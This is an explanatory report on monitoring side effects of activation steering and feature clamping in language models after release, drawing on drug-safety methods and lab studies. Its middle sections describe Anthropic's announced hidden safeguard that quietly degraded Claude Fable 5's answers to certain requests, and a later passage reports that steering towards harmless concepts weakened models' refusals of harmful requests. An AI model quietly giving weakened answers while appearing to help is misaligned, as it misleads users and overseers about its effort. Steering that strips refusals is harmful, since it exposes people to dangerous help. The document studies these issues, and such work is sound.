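# Monitoring steering and feature clamping for side effects after release

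## Steering, clamping and the drug-safety methods applied to them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers usually change how it behaves by training it further or by placing instructions before the user's message. They can also change some of the numbers the model computes to produce the next token, without changing its parameters or the user's words. Steering adds a chosen direction to those numbers. Clamping holds one recognisable pattern within them at a fixed value, whatever the input. An intervention is steering or clamping as a company applies it in a product, including its layer, its strength and any rule that switches it on.

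Interventions can have side effects, which are unintended changes in behaviour or outcome. Some are too infrequent, too slow or too local to appear in tests before release. Medicine has long had this problem with drugs, and a lab could borrow methods from pharmacovigilance, the discipline that developed to deal with it. Judging how well those methods would work depends partly on analogy. Researchers have measured side effects of steering in laboratories, but as of December 2026 no lab appears to have published results from monitoring a steered product after release.

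### Activations, layers and features

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the lists and adds it to them. The numbers at any point are the model's activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the residual stream as the representation passed between layers, from which the model finally derives its probabilities for the next token. A change to the activations halfway up the stack therefore goes through all the remaining layers before it affects the text, and the same change can have different effects in different conversations.

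Single numbers in a model's activations rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to accompany a recognisable concept or behaviour. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a small number of active features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features.

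An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder gives every feature an activation, f, which is either zero or positive. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations, h, as a weighted sum:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, b is a constant, and each d is one feature's direction in the model's activations. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and large feature activations, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes.

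Because there are millions of features, a second language model usually labels them after reading passages in which each is active, so a label is only a guess about what the feature tracks. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the Anthropic work on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reproduced its basic results. It also reported that a feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was strongly active on a sentence about a photographer's camera settings. Turning the feature down suppressed talk of exposure in photography too, a side effect that a tester who trusted the label would have had no reason to check for.

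### The steering formula and the clamping rule

In its standard form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also uses, steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations at one chosen layer and one position in the text, and v is the steering vector, which has the same length as h. The steering coefficient α sets how strongly v is applied, and h′ is the vector that the later layers receive. The model moves towards the behaviour that v represents when α is positive and away from it when α is negative.

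Developers usually make the vector by collecting examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, running both sets through the model, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a minimal version, Activation Addition, that needs only one pair of prompts, and a fuller one, Contrastive Activation Addition, that averages the difference over many pairs and then adds the vector at every token the model generates. Averaging removes accidents of wording, but not differences that run through the whole collection. If the flattering examples were also kinder, the vector for flattery contains some kindness, and subtracting it also makes the model less kind.

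Clamping goes through the SAE. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the reconstruction and the remaining error, replaced the activation of one feature with a fixed value c, left the error as it was, and passed the sum on to the next layers. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, so the rule comes down to

h′ = h + (c − f)d

where f is the activation the feature would have had and d is its direction. Clamping is thus a kind of steering in which the input helps to set the coefficient. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, draw a similar line between methods that "push" activations by a set amount and their own, which "sets" them at a chosen position.

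The difference matters for monitoring because a steering vector at a fixed coefficient shifts every token by the same amount, while clamping a feature to zero changes only the tokens where it would have been active, and changes them most where it would have been most active. Templeton and colleagues also clamped features to negative values, which shifts every token. They expressed clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training text and mostly stayed between −10 and 10. At around ±100, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. Ronge and colleagues use "clamping" to mean multiplying the feature's existing activation, so strengths from the two papers are not comparable.

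Researchers have not settled whether features or contrast vectors steer better. Templeton and colleagues picked seven cases in which feature steering had worked and found that vectors built from a few examples worked in only two of them, though they expected the gap to narrow with more examples. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, SAE steering has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. A monitoring scheme should therefore work for both methods.

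Monitoring also has to handle two ways of switching an intervention on. Templeton and colleagues applied their clamps to every input and at every token. In conditional steering, a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) turns the intervention on only when it detects a certain kind of request. An always-on intervention reaches every user, including those who gain nothing from it, while a conditional one reaches fewer people, and which people it reaches depends partly on the classifier's mistakes. The conversations that trigger a conditional intervention also differ from the rest before it is applied, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

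### Why regulators keep watching approved drugs

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines pharmacovigilance as covering the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects and other medicine-related problems. It is needed after approval because clinical trials are limited. *Characteristics of safety information obtained from postmarketing observational studies* repeats a description of trials as "too few, too simple, too narrow, too median-aged and too brief".

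*Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median number of people studied before approval was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases. Of the 84 medicines meant for long-term use, 49 had been taken for a year or more by fewer than 1,000 people before approval, though the international guideline minimum is only 100.

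The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is an example of what this lets through. A 2007 analysis that pooled many trials found about 36 heart attacks per 10,000 patients in the comparison groups and estimated that the drug multiplied the odds by 1.43. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each arm to show that increase reliably. The drug was already on the market when the 2007 analysis was published, and European regulators later suspended it.

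Trials are limited by whom they include and how long they last, as well as by their size. *Advancing the inclusion of pregnant and lactating populations in HIV PrEP research* reports that few studies of drugs that prevent HIV infection have followed children for more than a year after exposure in the womb or through breast milk. A larger trial with the usual participants and duration would not have shown whether the drugs affect these children later.

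Drug regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug's release, and three of their terms come up often in discussions of the subject. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited account of a suspected harm, from a patient or doctor in medicine, or from a user, customer or member of staff for an AI product. A signal is evidence of a possible link between an intervention and a harm that is strong enough to investigate. Disproportionality analysis checks whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than for others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats a high share as a reason to look more closely at the reports, not as proof that the drug caused the harm. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* points out that patients and doctors report only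 a low and variable number of cases.

### An intervention as a drug

Drug evaluation has already served as a model for evaluating AI. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) proposed four phases for AI systems in healthcare, based on medical evaluation and running from preclinical work to surveillance after release. The parallel is in one respect closer for steering, because the intervention, like a drug, is a single, separable addition to a system that also runs without it.

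The steering coefficient corresponds to a drug's dose, and some researchers already use that language. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them), reports "dose–response curves". But a coefficient is a less dependable unit than a milligram. Ogasawara and colleagues warn that the same nominal strength can have very different effects with different vectors. In their test of a vector for power-seeking, the effect peaked at a coefficient of about 0.5 and declined above that. A coefficient therefore has a stable meaning only for one vector, at one layer of one model. With a clamp, even a fixed setting gives a dose that varies from token to token.

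The equivalent of a patient is either a conversation or a user, depending on the harm. A rude answer occurs within one conversation. Growing reliance on bad advice develops over weeks, so counting conversations would record one affected user as dozens of apparently healthy patients. An exposure can therefore be a conversation or a user that received the intervention.

A lab is in several ways better placed than a drug regulator to deal with side effects. It can log which conversations ran with the intervention and at what strength, whereas a regulator often has to infer who took a drug, and how much, from prescriptions and patients' memories. It can switch the intervention off everywhere at once, although that does not undo harm already done. It can also replay a stored conversation with the intervention on and off, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's history without the drug.

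AI systems, however, change faster than drugs. A tablet sold today contains the same compound as one sold ten years ago, so evidence about it accumulates. Morley and colleagues note that AI systems may update themselves after their initial review. A steering vector is specific to one model's activations, so a lab that replaces the model has to compute a new vector, and the old vector's safety record is at best suggestive about the new one. Use also changes as people find new tasks for a product and it gains users in new countries. A monitoring method that has worked well for drugs would be of little use here if it needed five years of reports.

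### Rare, delayed and distribution-specific harm

A harm is rare if it occurs so seldom that a test of ordinary size will probably contain no cases of it, or too few to distinguish from chance. For example, a coding assistant might, when steered, delete a user's files in one session out of 100,000.

A harm is delayed if it appears only some time after exposure, or only after repeated exposure. Suppose a company steers a tutoring program to be more encouraging. Its pupils enjoy the lessons but do worse in an exam three months later, even though each conversation looks fine when read by itself.

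Distribution-specific harm affects certain users, languages or tasks and is nearly absent elsewhere, so an average over all traffic hides it. Ronge and colleagues found a harmless example in a feature labelled "references to coffee", which was active on the letters "coff" in general. When they turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", a side effect that tests built around coffee would have missed.

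The running example is an invented case of a side effect that is rare and concentrated in one group of users. An assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. Its developer finds it too flattering and clamps a flattery feature low. The clamp reduces flattery as intended, but it may also have made the assistant dismissive towards users in distress. Such dismissive replies occur in 2 of every 10,000 conversations without the clamp and 6 of every 10,000 with it.

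Although the figures are made up, the link between flattery and warmth is real. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a small open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0 and its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 26.5. In the warmth test, the model chose between a very warm and a very cold reply with the same content, and the researchers' description of coldness includes curt and dismissive answers. Correcting for the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth vectors and adding warmth back raised the warmth score to only about 43. This was an older model choosing between set answers under steering, so the result makes the suspected harm plausible but doesn't show how often it would occur in a product. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which studies how people perceive chatbots, similarly reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and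 warns that the qualities that make an AI feel understanding may also make it sycophantic.

At full release, the clamp in the example would raise the number of dismissive replies from 2,000 to 6,000 a day. But a test on 1,708 randomly chosen conversations, the size of the median drug programme, would be expected to contain only about one such reply. If a user complained about a dismissive reply, there would be a one-in-three chance that it would have happened without the clamp.

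Duijnhoven and colleagues' table of sample sizes includes a harm with the same proportions, a threefold increase from a base of 1 in 5,000. Detecting it takes 39,228 people in each group, at the usual standards of an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ordinary drug trials are far smaller, while the assistant has enough conversations to fill both groups in under 15 minutes. However, the lab has no diagnoses to work from. A heart attack generally leads to a hospital and a record, but a dismissive reply leaves only a transcript that looks much like the others. The lab would have to find roughly 8 such replies in one group and 24 in the other among nearly 80,000 conversations.

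## Where steering has been used in products

Companies have offered steered models to the public since 2024, mostly as opt-in demonstrations or as tools that let users do the steering. The prominent exception is Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose assistant that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic announced that it would weaken the model's answers to certain requests without telling the user, and listed steering vectors among its methods. It dropped the secrecy within about two days.

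### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model, both released on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same parameters, went on general release with extra safeguards. Three of these safeguards were visible to users. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about distillation (training another model on Claude's output), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

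A fourth, hidden safeguard applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic was concerned that Fable would speed up rival developers whose models carry similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but it wanted a restriction that would also work on people willing to break those terms.

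The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the original announcement in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters. The words "such as" and "or" leave open which method the released product used. The revised card refers only to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of them. A large lab therefore announced steering as an option for a mass-market product, Fable 5, but its use there is unconfirmed.

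Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard was designed to worsen answers to forbidden requests, so this intended decline would not count as a side effect. Side effects would include worse answers to harmless requests that the classifier mistook for forbidden ones, and any unplanned faults in answers to forbidden requests.

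Anthropic did find one unplanned fault. According to section 7.6 of the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, and the model's behaviour looked like distress. Anthropic then tracked apparent distress through outward signs and probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. It reported that the launched version caused no increase over the model without the safeguard. This is the nearest thing to a published monitoring result for an intervention of this kind, and it rightly compares the same outcome with and without the intervention. But the outcome was the model's apparent welfare, and the section doesn't give the number of conversations or the size of any difference. It also has no equivalent comparison for users whose harmless requests the classifier had flagged.

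### The objections and the switch to visible fallback

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) collected much of it in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while denying it to everyone else, which would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that researchers applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse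 help with the AI part of their work.

Some of these complaints are about secrecy. Others, like Howard's, are about the restriction itself and would apply just as well to an open refusal. In his review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but he called the hidden restriction a serious mistake.

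Anthropic withdrew its original choice but defended it on practical grounds. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed a quick launch with "very few false positives" (harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake). The argument is plausible, because someone trying to evade the classifier can see from a visible refusal whether each attempt has worked, so the developer has to flag a wide margin of similar requests as well. But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate in the statement, and users whose harmless requests were flagged couldn't report the mistake because they had no way of knowing about it.

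On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's revised card of 11 June, its apps would show users which model had answered. Customers who reach Claude through their own software would get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had opted in to automatic fallback.

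Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company also cited national security, particularly the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to get more out of their own chips. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The visible safeguard might therefore interrupt more harmless work than the hidden one, which was supposedly precise, but Fable's users could now see when this happened and complain.

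Two days is also too short to learn much about rare harm. If the invented assistant with 10 million conversations a day applied an intervention to 0.03% of them, 3,000 conversations a day would receive it. Collecting the 39,228 exposed conversations needed to detect a threefold increase from 1 in 5,000 would take about 13 days. It would take longer with the exposed conversations concentrated in a few organisations, because a lab learns less from many conversations with one customer than from the same number with unrelated customers.

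Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers the next version of the model and again describes a general-release form, Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, describes Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. Both descriptions fit the visible design that Anthropic adopted in June, but they are too general to show whether any steering remained.

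### Demonstrations and tools for users

In the first well-known public use of steering, Anthropic let anyone on its website talk for 24 hours in 2024 to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Users had to click a bridge logo to reach the model, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* warned them that it might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. The announcement reports no monitoring of the people who tried it. Monitoring would have had limited value because visitors came to see the side effects and few would have relied on the answers.

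Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers a more practical demonstration, made with Anthropic. Visitors can compare an ordinary Llama 70B with a version whose activations are capped to make it less sycophantic and less likely to produce harmful replies. They can also try to make the capped version fail in their own conversations. Only people who choose to test the capped version encounter it, and they see the ordinary version too.

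In 2024, Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining and altering models, launched a commercial service called Ember. It let software developers steer two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A function called Auto Steer took a short description of the desired behaviour and chose which features to adjust and how strongly. Early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and two AI safety firms, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Anyone using a product built on Ember would also have been exposed to the steering, perhaps without knowing it.

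Goodfire filtered user inputs and model outputs for misuse of the service, and removed harmful features before release. Neither measure would detect a steered model that had become less accurate on ordinary questions, and *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) later found substantial losses of quality with Auto Steer. Responsibility for side effects was also split between Goodfire, which could see the steering settings, and its customers, who would hear from the people affected. Goodfire has retired the service, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

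Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an open model with steering built in from the start. The model was trained to pass most of its computation through about 33,000 concepts that the company specified and about 100,000 that the model learned on its own. Each concept adds a separate amount to the scores the model uses to pick its next words, so a user can raise or lower one concept directly. People who download the model can run it without Guide Labs having any record of how they steer it or what happens next.

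In June 2026 the company put a version of the model into Clarity, an invitation-only chat product. Users can amplify or suppress a chosen concept and view the steered and unsteered answers side by side. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) asked it to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. After they suppressed a concept labelled "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that this allowed more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One description is weak evidence for that, especially because a hiring tool needs words for people's roles, which suppressing this concept could affect. Guide Labs' announcements of the model and the product report no monitoring for side effects among users.

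Ramp, which sells expense-management software, runs a public playground called Steer. A visitor names any concept, the system builds a steering vector from about 70 pairs of sentences, and the visitor chats with a model that brings every subject back to that concept. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes the testing before release in unusual detail. The team first used Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, and found that a version steered towards pizza sometimes switched to Mandarin mid-reply. They moved to Google's Gemma 3 27B and generated 1,280 test replies, covering every combination of eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. A second language model graded the replies, mainly for coherence and how often the concept appeared.

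Those tests helped Ramp Labs find settings that kept the model coherent. They were not designed to find harm, and they covered only four concepts, while the site accepts any concept. The strongest setting offered for Gemma is 1.0, above the highest strength tested, 0.75, although Ramp Labs says it calibrated its settings on a range of concept types. It reports no results from monitoring what happened when visitors used the site. That is reasonable for a playground, but it means even the best-documented public use provides no evidence about side effects after release.

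### Why large labs seldom need to steer

There may be few commercial examples because there are few reasons to steer. Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, argues that large labs have little use for altering a model while it runs because they can train it to behave as they want. Ordinary customers would have more use for steering, but they cannot access the activations of the leading commercial models. For most simple applications, prompting also works better, since a user who wants longer answers can ask for them.

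Goedecke writes as an outsider and invites people at the labs to correct him. Readers have already corrected part of his argument by pointing out that steering can change some trained behaviour that prompting cannot, most notably a model's refusal of requests. One of them was the programmer known as antirez, who built steering into DwarfStar 4, a program for running a single open model on one's own computer. He added that changing a model's parameters can damage its abilities more than steering does, because a developer can limit steering to when it is needed. Plant and Guo also concede that a better prompt can often amplify a concept, but they consider prompts less reliable for suppressing one, which is what the invented flattery clamp does.

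Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* also argues that even a modest change in behaviour through training can take thousands of labelled examples, and that each new goal requires further training. This burden matters more to a small company than to a large lab. Guide Labs has an interest in making this argument because it has a steerable model to promote.

The Fable 5 announcement suggests that a large lab might still want steering when it needs to change a model's behavior on only some requests. Anthropic wanted the same model to work at full capability for some requests and reduced capability for others, and a steering vector can be switched on for a single request. If labs usually use steering for this reason, the interventions that most need monitoring will often be conditional and affect a small, unrepresentative share of traffic. An always-on clamp like the one in the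 running example would be easier to study, but a lab could often replace it with training.

### The case against undisclosed interventions

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most general argument against what Anthropic first announced. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it trains Claude to behave, states that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought points out that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke this commitment without any change to the model's training. A published training target therefore gives the public little assurance if the company can alter the model's behaviour afterwards.

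Forethought also worries that a classifier could make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or make an impartial one favour a particular government. Such a change could apply to a single political party or person. It would be easier to hide than a change in training, and a company could withdraw it quickly. Governments might also press companies to use the ability once it existed. Forethought presents these as possibilities and cites no case of a company doing them. Most would be equally possible with hidden changes to the prompt, so a ban on steering alone would not prevent them.

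Its first proposal is a pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. Companies would have to disclose any conditional intervention prominently, not deep in a system card. The second is a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, including anything the company adds to the trained model. A system spec would cover the flattery clamp in the running example, but the pledge would not. The clamp applies to every conversation, so it is not conditional, even though its harm falls mainly on users in distress.

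Anthropic's point about probing is still a real objection to full disclosure, at least for safeguards against deliberate misuse. A company could try to address it by announcing that a safeguard exists but hiding when it triggers. Anthropic did roughly this in the original card, and researchers could not tell whether any particular answer was affected. The objection is much weaker for a change like the flattery clamp, because there is no adversary to hide it from.

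Outsiders would also need a way to check that a company was keeping its promise. Forethought would rely at first on employees to report violations and later on independent verification. An outside auditor would need a record of which interventions were used in each conversation, and a lab needs the same record to look for side effects.

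## Side effects measured in experiments

Companies have published almost nothing about the side effects of steering in their products, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers run the same model with and without an intervention on a fixed set of prompts and compare the scores. If they test enough prompts, a difference in scores is good evidence that the intervention caused it, because only the intervention and chance differ between the two runs. But the researchers choose the prompts, so the scores don't measure how often a side effect would occur in real conversations.

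According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 critique, steering vectors tended to degrade a model's performance, often severely, and many early studies either did not measure the loss or used methods that understated it. Researchers have since tested side effects more thoroughly, especially in 2026.

### How strength changes the side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test on a commercial model, examined 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the steered model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features.

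If all features shared the same range of clamp values, a lab could find the limit for one feature and apply it to the rest. It would still have to find a new limit for each model and method, and the limit can be abrupt. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature high in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to make it refuse more harmful requests. They reported results for clamp values of 10 and 12.

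| Phi-3 Mini | No clamp | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers to school maths problems | 83% | 70% | 36% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by about 5 percentage points, but lowered scores by a further 23 points on MMLU and 34 points in maths. A lab that tested this clamp at 10 and later raised it slightly, perhaps because some harmful requests were still getting through, would have had a much worse model with no obvious warning from the earlier test.

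*Mind the Performance Gap* tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which chose the steering strength automatically. The researchers requested 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions and explained their reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model got 46% of the answers right with Auto Steer, compared with 66% when the researchers requested the styles in the prompt instead and 64% when they requested no style. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 73%, 87% and 86% under the same three conditions.

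Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting did, scoring 3.3 against 3.0 on a five-point scale for the smaller model. Its accuracy figures may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it in the required format. But they found that answers without the mark were usually incoherent, so a customer would have had little use for them either.

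The loss of accuracy also varied greatly by style. The smaller model got 61% of its answers right when steered to be concise, but only 25% when steered to be educational and accessible. The model's ordinary answers to academic questions contained almost no humour or emotion. Auto Steer added a lot of both, and accuracy fell to about a third.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, testing 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods included prompting and further training as alternatives to steering. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects again generally increased as the model expressed the target concept more strongly. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the paper's main prompting method without also causing more side effects overall. Methods that learned the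 intervention through training tended to do better than those that computed it directly from activations.

The comparison probably makes steering look somewhat worse than it would in a product. Yang and colleagues took much of their design from an earlier benchmark, AxBench. As Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, AxBench requires a model to bring in a concept even when it has nothing to do with the user's question. Bringing in an unrelated concept makes an answer less relevant, while using a clamp to remove flattery need not. However, the prompting baseline was tested on the same task and had fewer side effects.

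Side effects do not always grow steadily with the size of an intervention. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, studied LlavaGuard, a model that checks images for unsafe content. They ranked the features associated with one kind of harm, clamped different numbers of the top-ranked features to zero, and had a classifier read the sparse autoencoder's features for harmless examples. The classifier's average benign score, which should have been high, was 0% with one feature clamped, 75% with two, 99% with four and 100% with eight, but 0% again with 16 or more. Testing only one or two of these settings could therefore have misled a tester about whether the method worked or whether clamping more features was safe.

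In a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, Park and colleagues found no number of clamped features that suppressed the harm signal without affecting harmless examples. But their classifier used the same features that the clamp changed, so these swings may be much larger than any change in what the models write. When they applied a gentler intervention to LlavaGuard and examined its replies, the share judged unsafe fell by only 3.5 or 7.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, and replies to harmless examples did not get worse. Nobody has shown the reversal in the model's replies, only in its internal signals.

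### One vector with four effects

All these studies assume that a larger coefficient gives more of the same behaviour, along with more side effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this need not hold. The hypothesis is that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. In the version Hewitt tests, the length of a vector along that direction gives the concept's intensity, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

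Hewitt trained one steering vector to work with four values of the coefficient α. Each value steered the model towards a different task, such as writing negative responses, and not towards the other three. Changing α changed the vector's length but not its direction. This is possible because the layers after the intervention respond nonlinearly to their input, so doubling the added vector can have a different effect on the text, not just a stronger one.

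In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task. Adding the vectors together steered the model towards a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have these properties, so one could object that vectors built from ordinary examples would behave better. Hewitt responds that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" steering vector and that trained vectors often steer better than averaged ones, but accepts that some directions may really behave linearly. The experiments do not make it likely that a flattery vector would suddenly produce something unrelated at twice the strength, but they do mean that a lab can't rule this out from theory alone. It has to test the strength it will use, and test two interventions together if it will apply both to the same conversation.

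### Side effects on unrelated behaviour

A feature's label is often a poor guide to what else the feature will change. When Anthropic raised a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 4%. MMLU accuracy held up over the range where these shifts occurred, so a lab that checked only for lost knowledge would have missed them.

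Some of the unplanned effects were good. Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic measured. In preliminary tests, prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features, so the problem may not be unique to steering. Each score used only ten sampled answers per question, and the researchers warned that the resulting noise limited their ability to detect subtle effects.

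Phi-3 Mini's maths score fell when it was steered to refuse because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its benchmark answers and found none. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, some of the losses were even larger. Amplifying refusal in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered its MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

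Amplifying a feature therefore seems able to damage other abilities whatever the feature represents, though O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know why. Their SAE was fairly small, with 24,576 features, and they suggest that a larger one with more specific features might allow more precise steering. They also set their clamps high. The flattery clamp in the running example turns a feature down, which may be gentler because a clamp to zero leaves many tokens unchanged.

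Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found almost the opposite pattern of damage. They used five methods to steer three open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, towards answering harmful requests or away from hallucination (making things up) or social bias. They then measured everything they had not meant to change, using 17 datasets in all. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is in essence

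entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

where the average covers all the datasets outside the target. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, changed much more, as did moral and political judgements. The highest figures were above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Squaring the differences makes improvements count as much as losses, so these figures give the size of the disturbance and not the amount of harm.

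Part of the disagreement about reasoning probably comes from how the researchers chose their interventions. Siu and colleagues did not clamp SAE features, and they screened out steering directions that greatly altered the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this screen, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. A developer who screens the same way can expect less of the more obvious damage to reasoning. The remaining side effects would mostly be in how the model treats people, which is harder to score than maths and is where the flattery clamp is suspected of doing harm.

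Steering against the same kind of hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. A lab that replaces its model therefore can't assume that steering the new one will have the same side effects, or even side effects in the same direction.

Steering can also weaken refusals, which is a more serious side effect. After researchers steered open models towards harmless concepts such as Portugal, the models answered some harmful requests that they normally refuse. A concept that has this effect on one request usually doesn't have it on another, so a lab can't list the dangerous features and avoid them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes many others, aiming to predict such effects before release.

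### When the setting changes

An intervention may pass every test in one setting and still cause harm in another. Goyal and Daumé divide the question of whether steering changes only its target into three parts:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target, which the developer wants to preserve.
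- Robust specificity means that it still keeps this related behaviour when the inputs change, for instance when users try to get round its safeguards.

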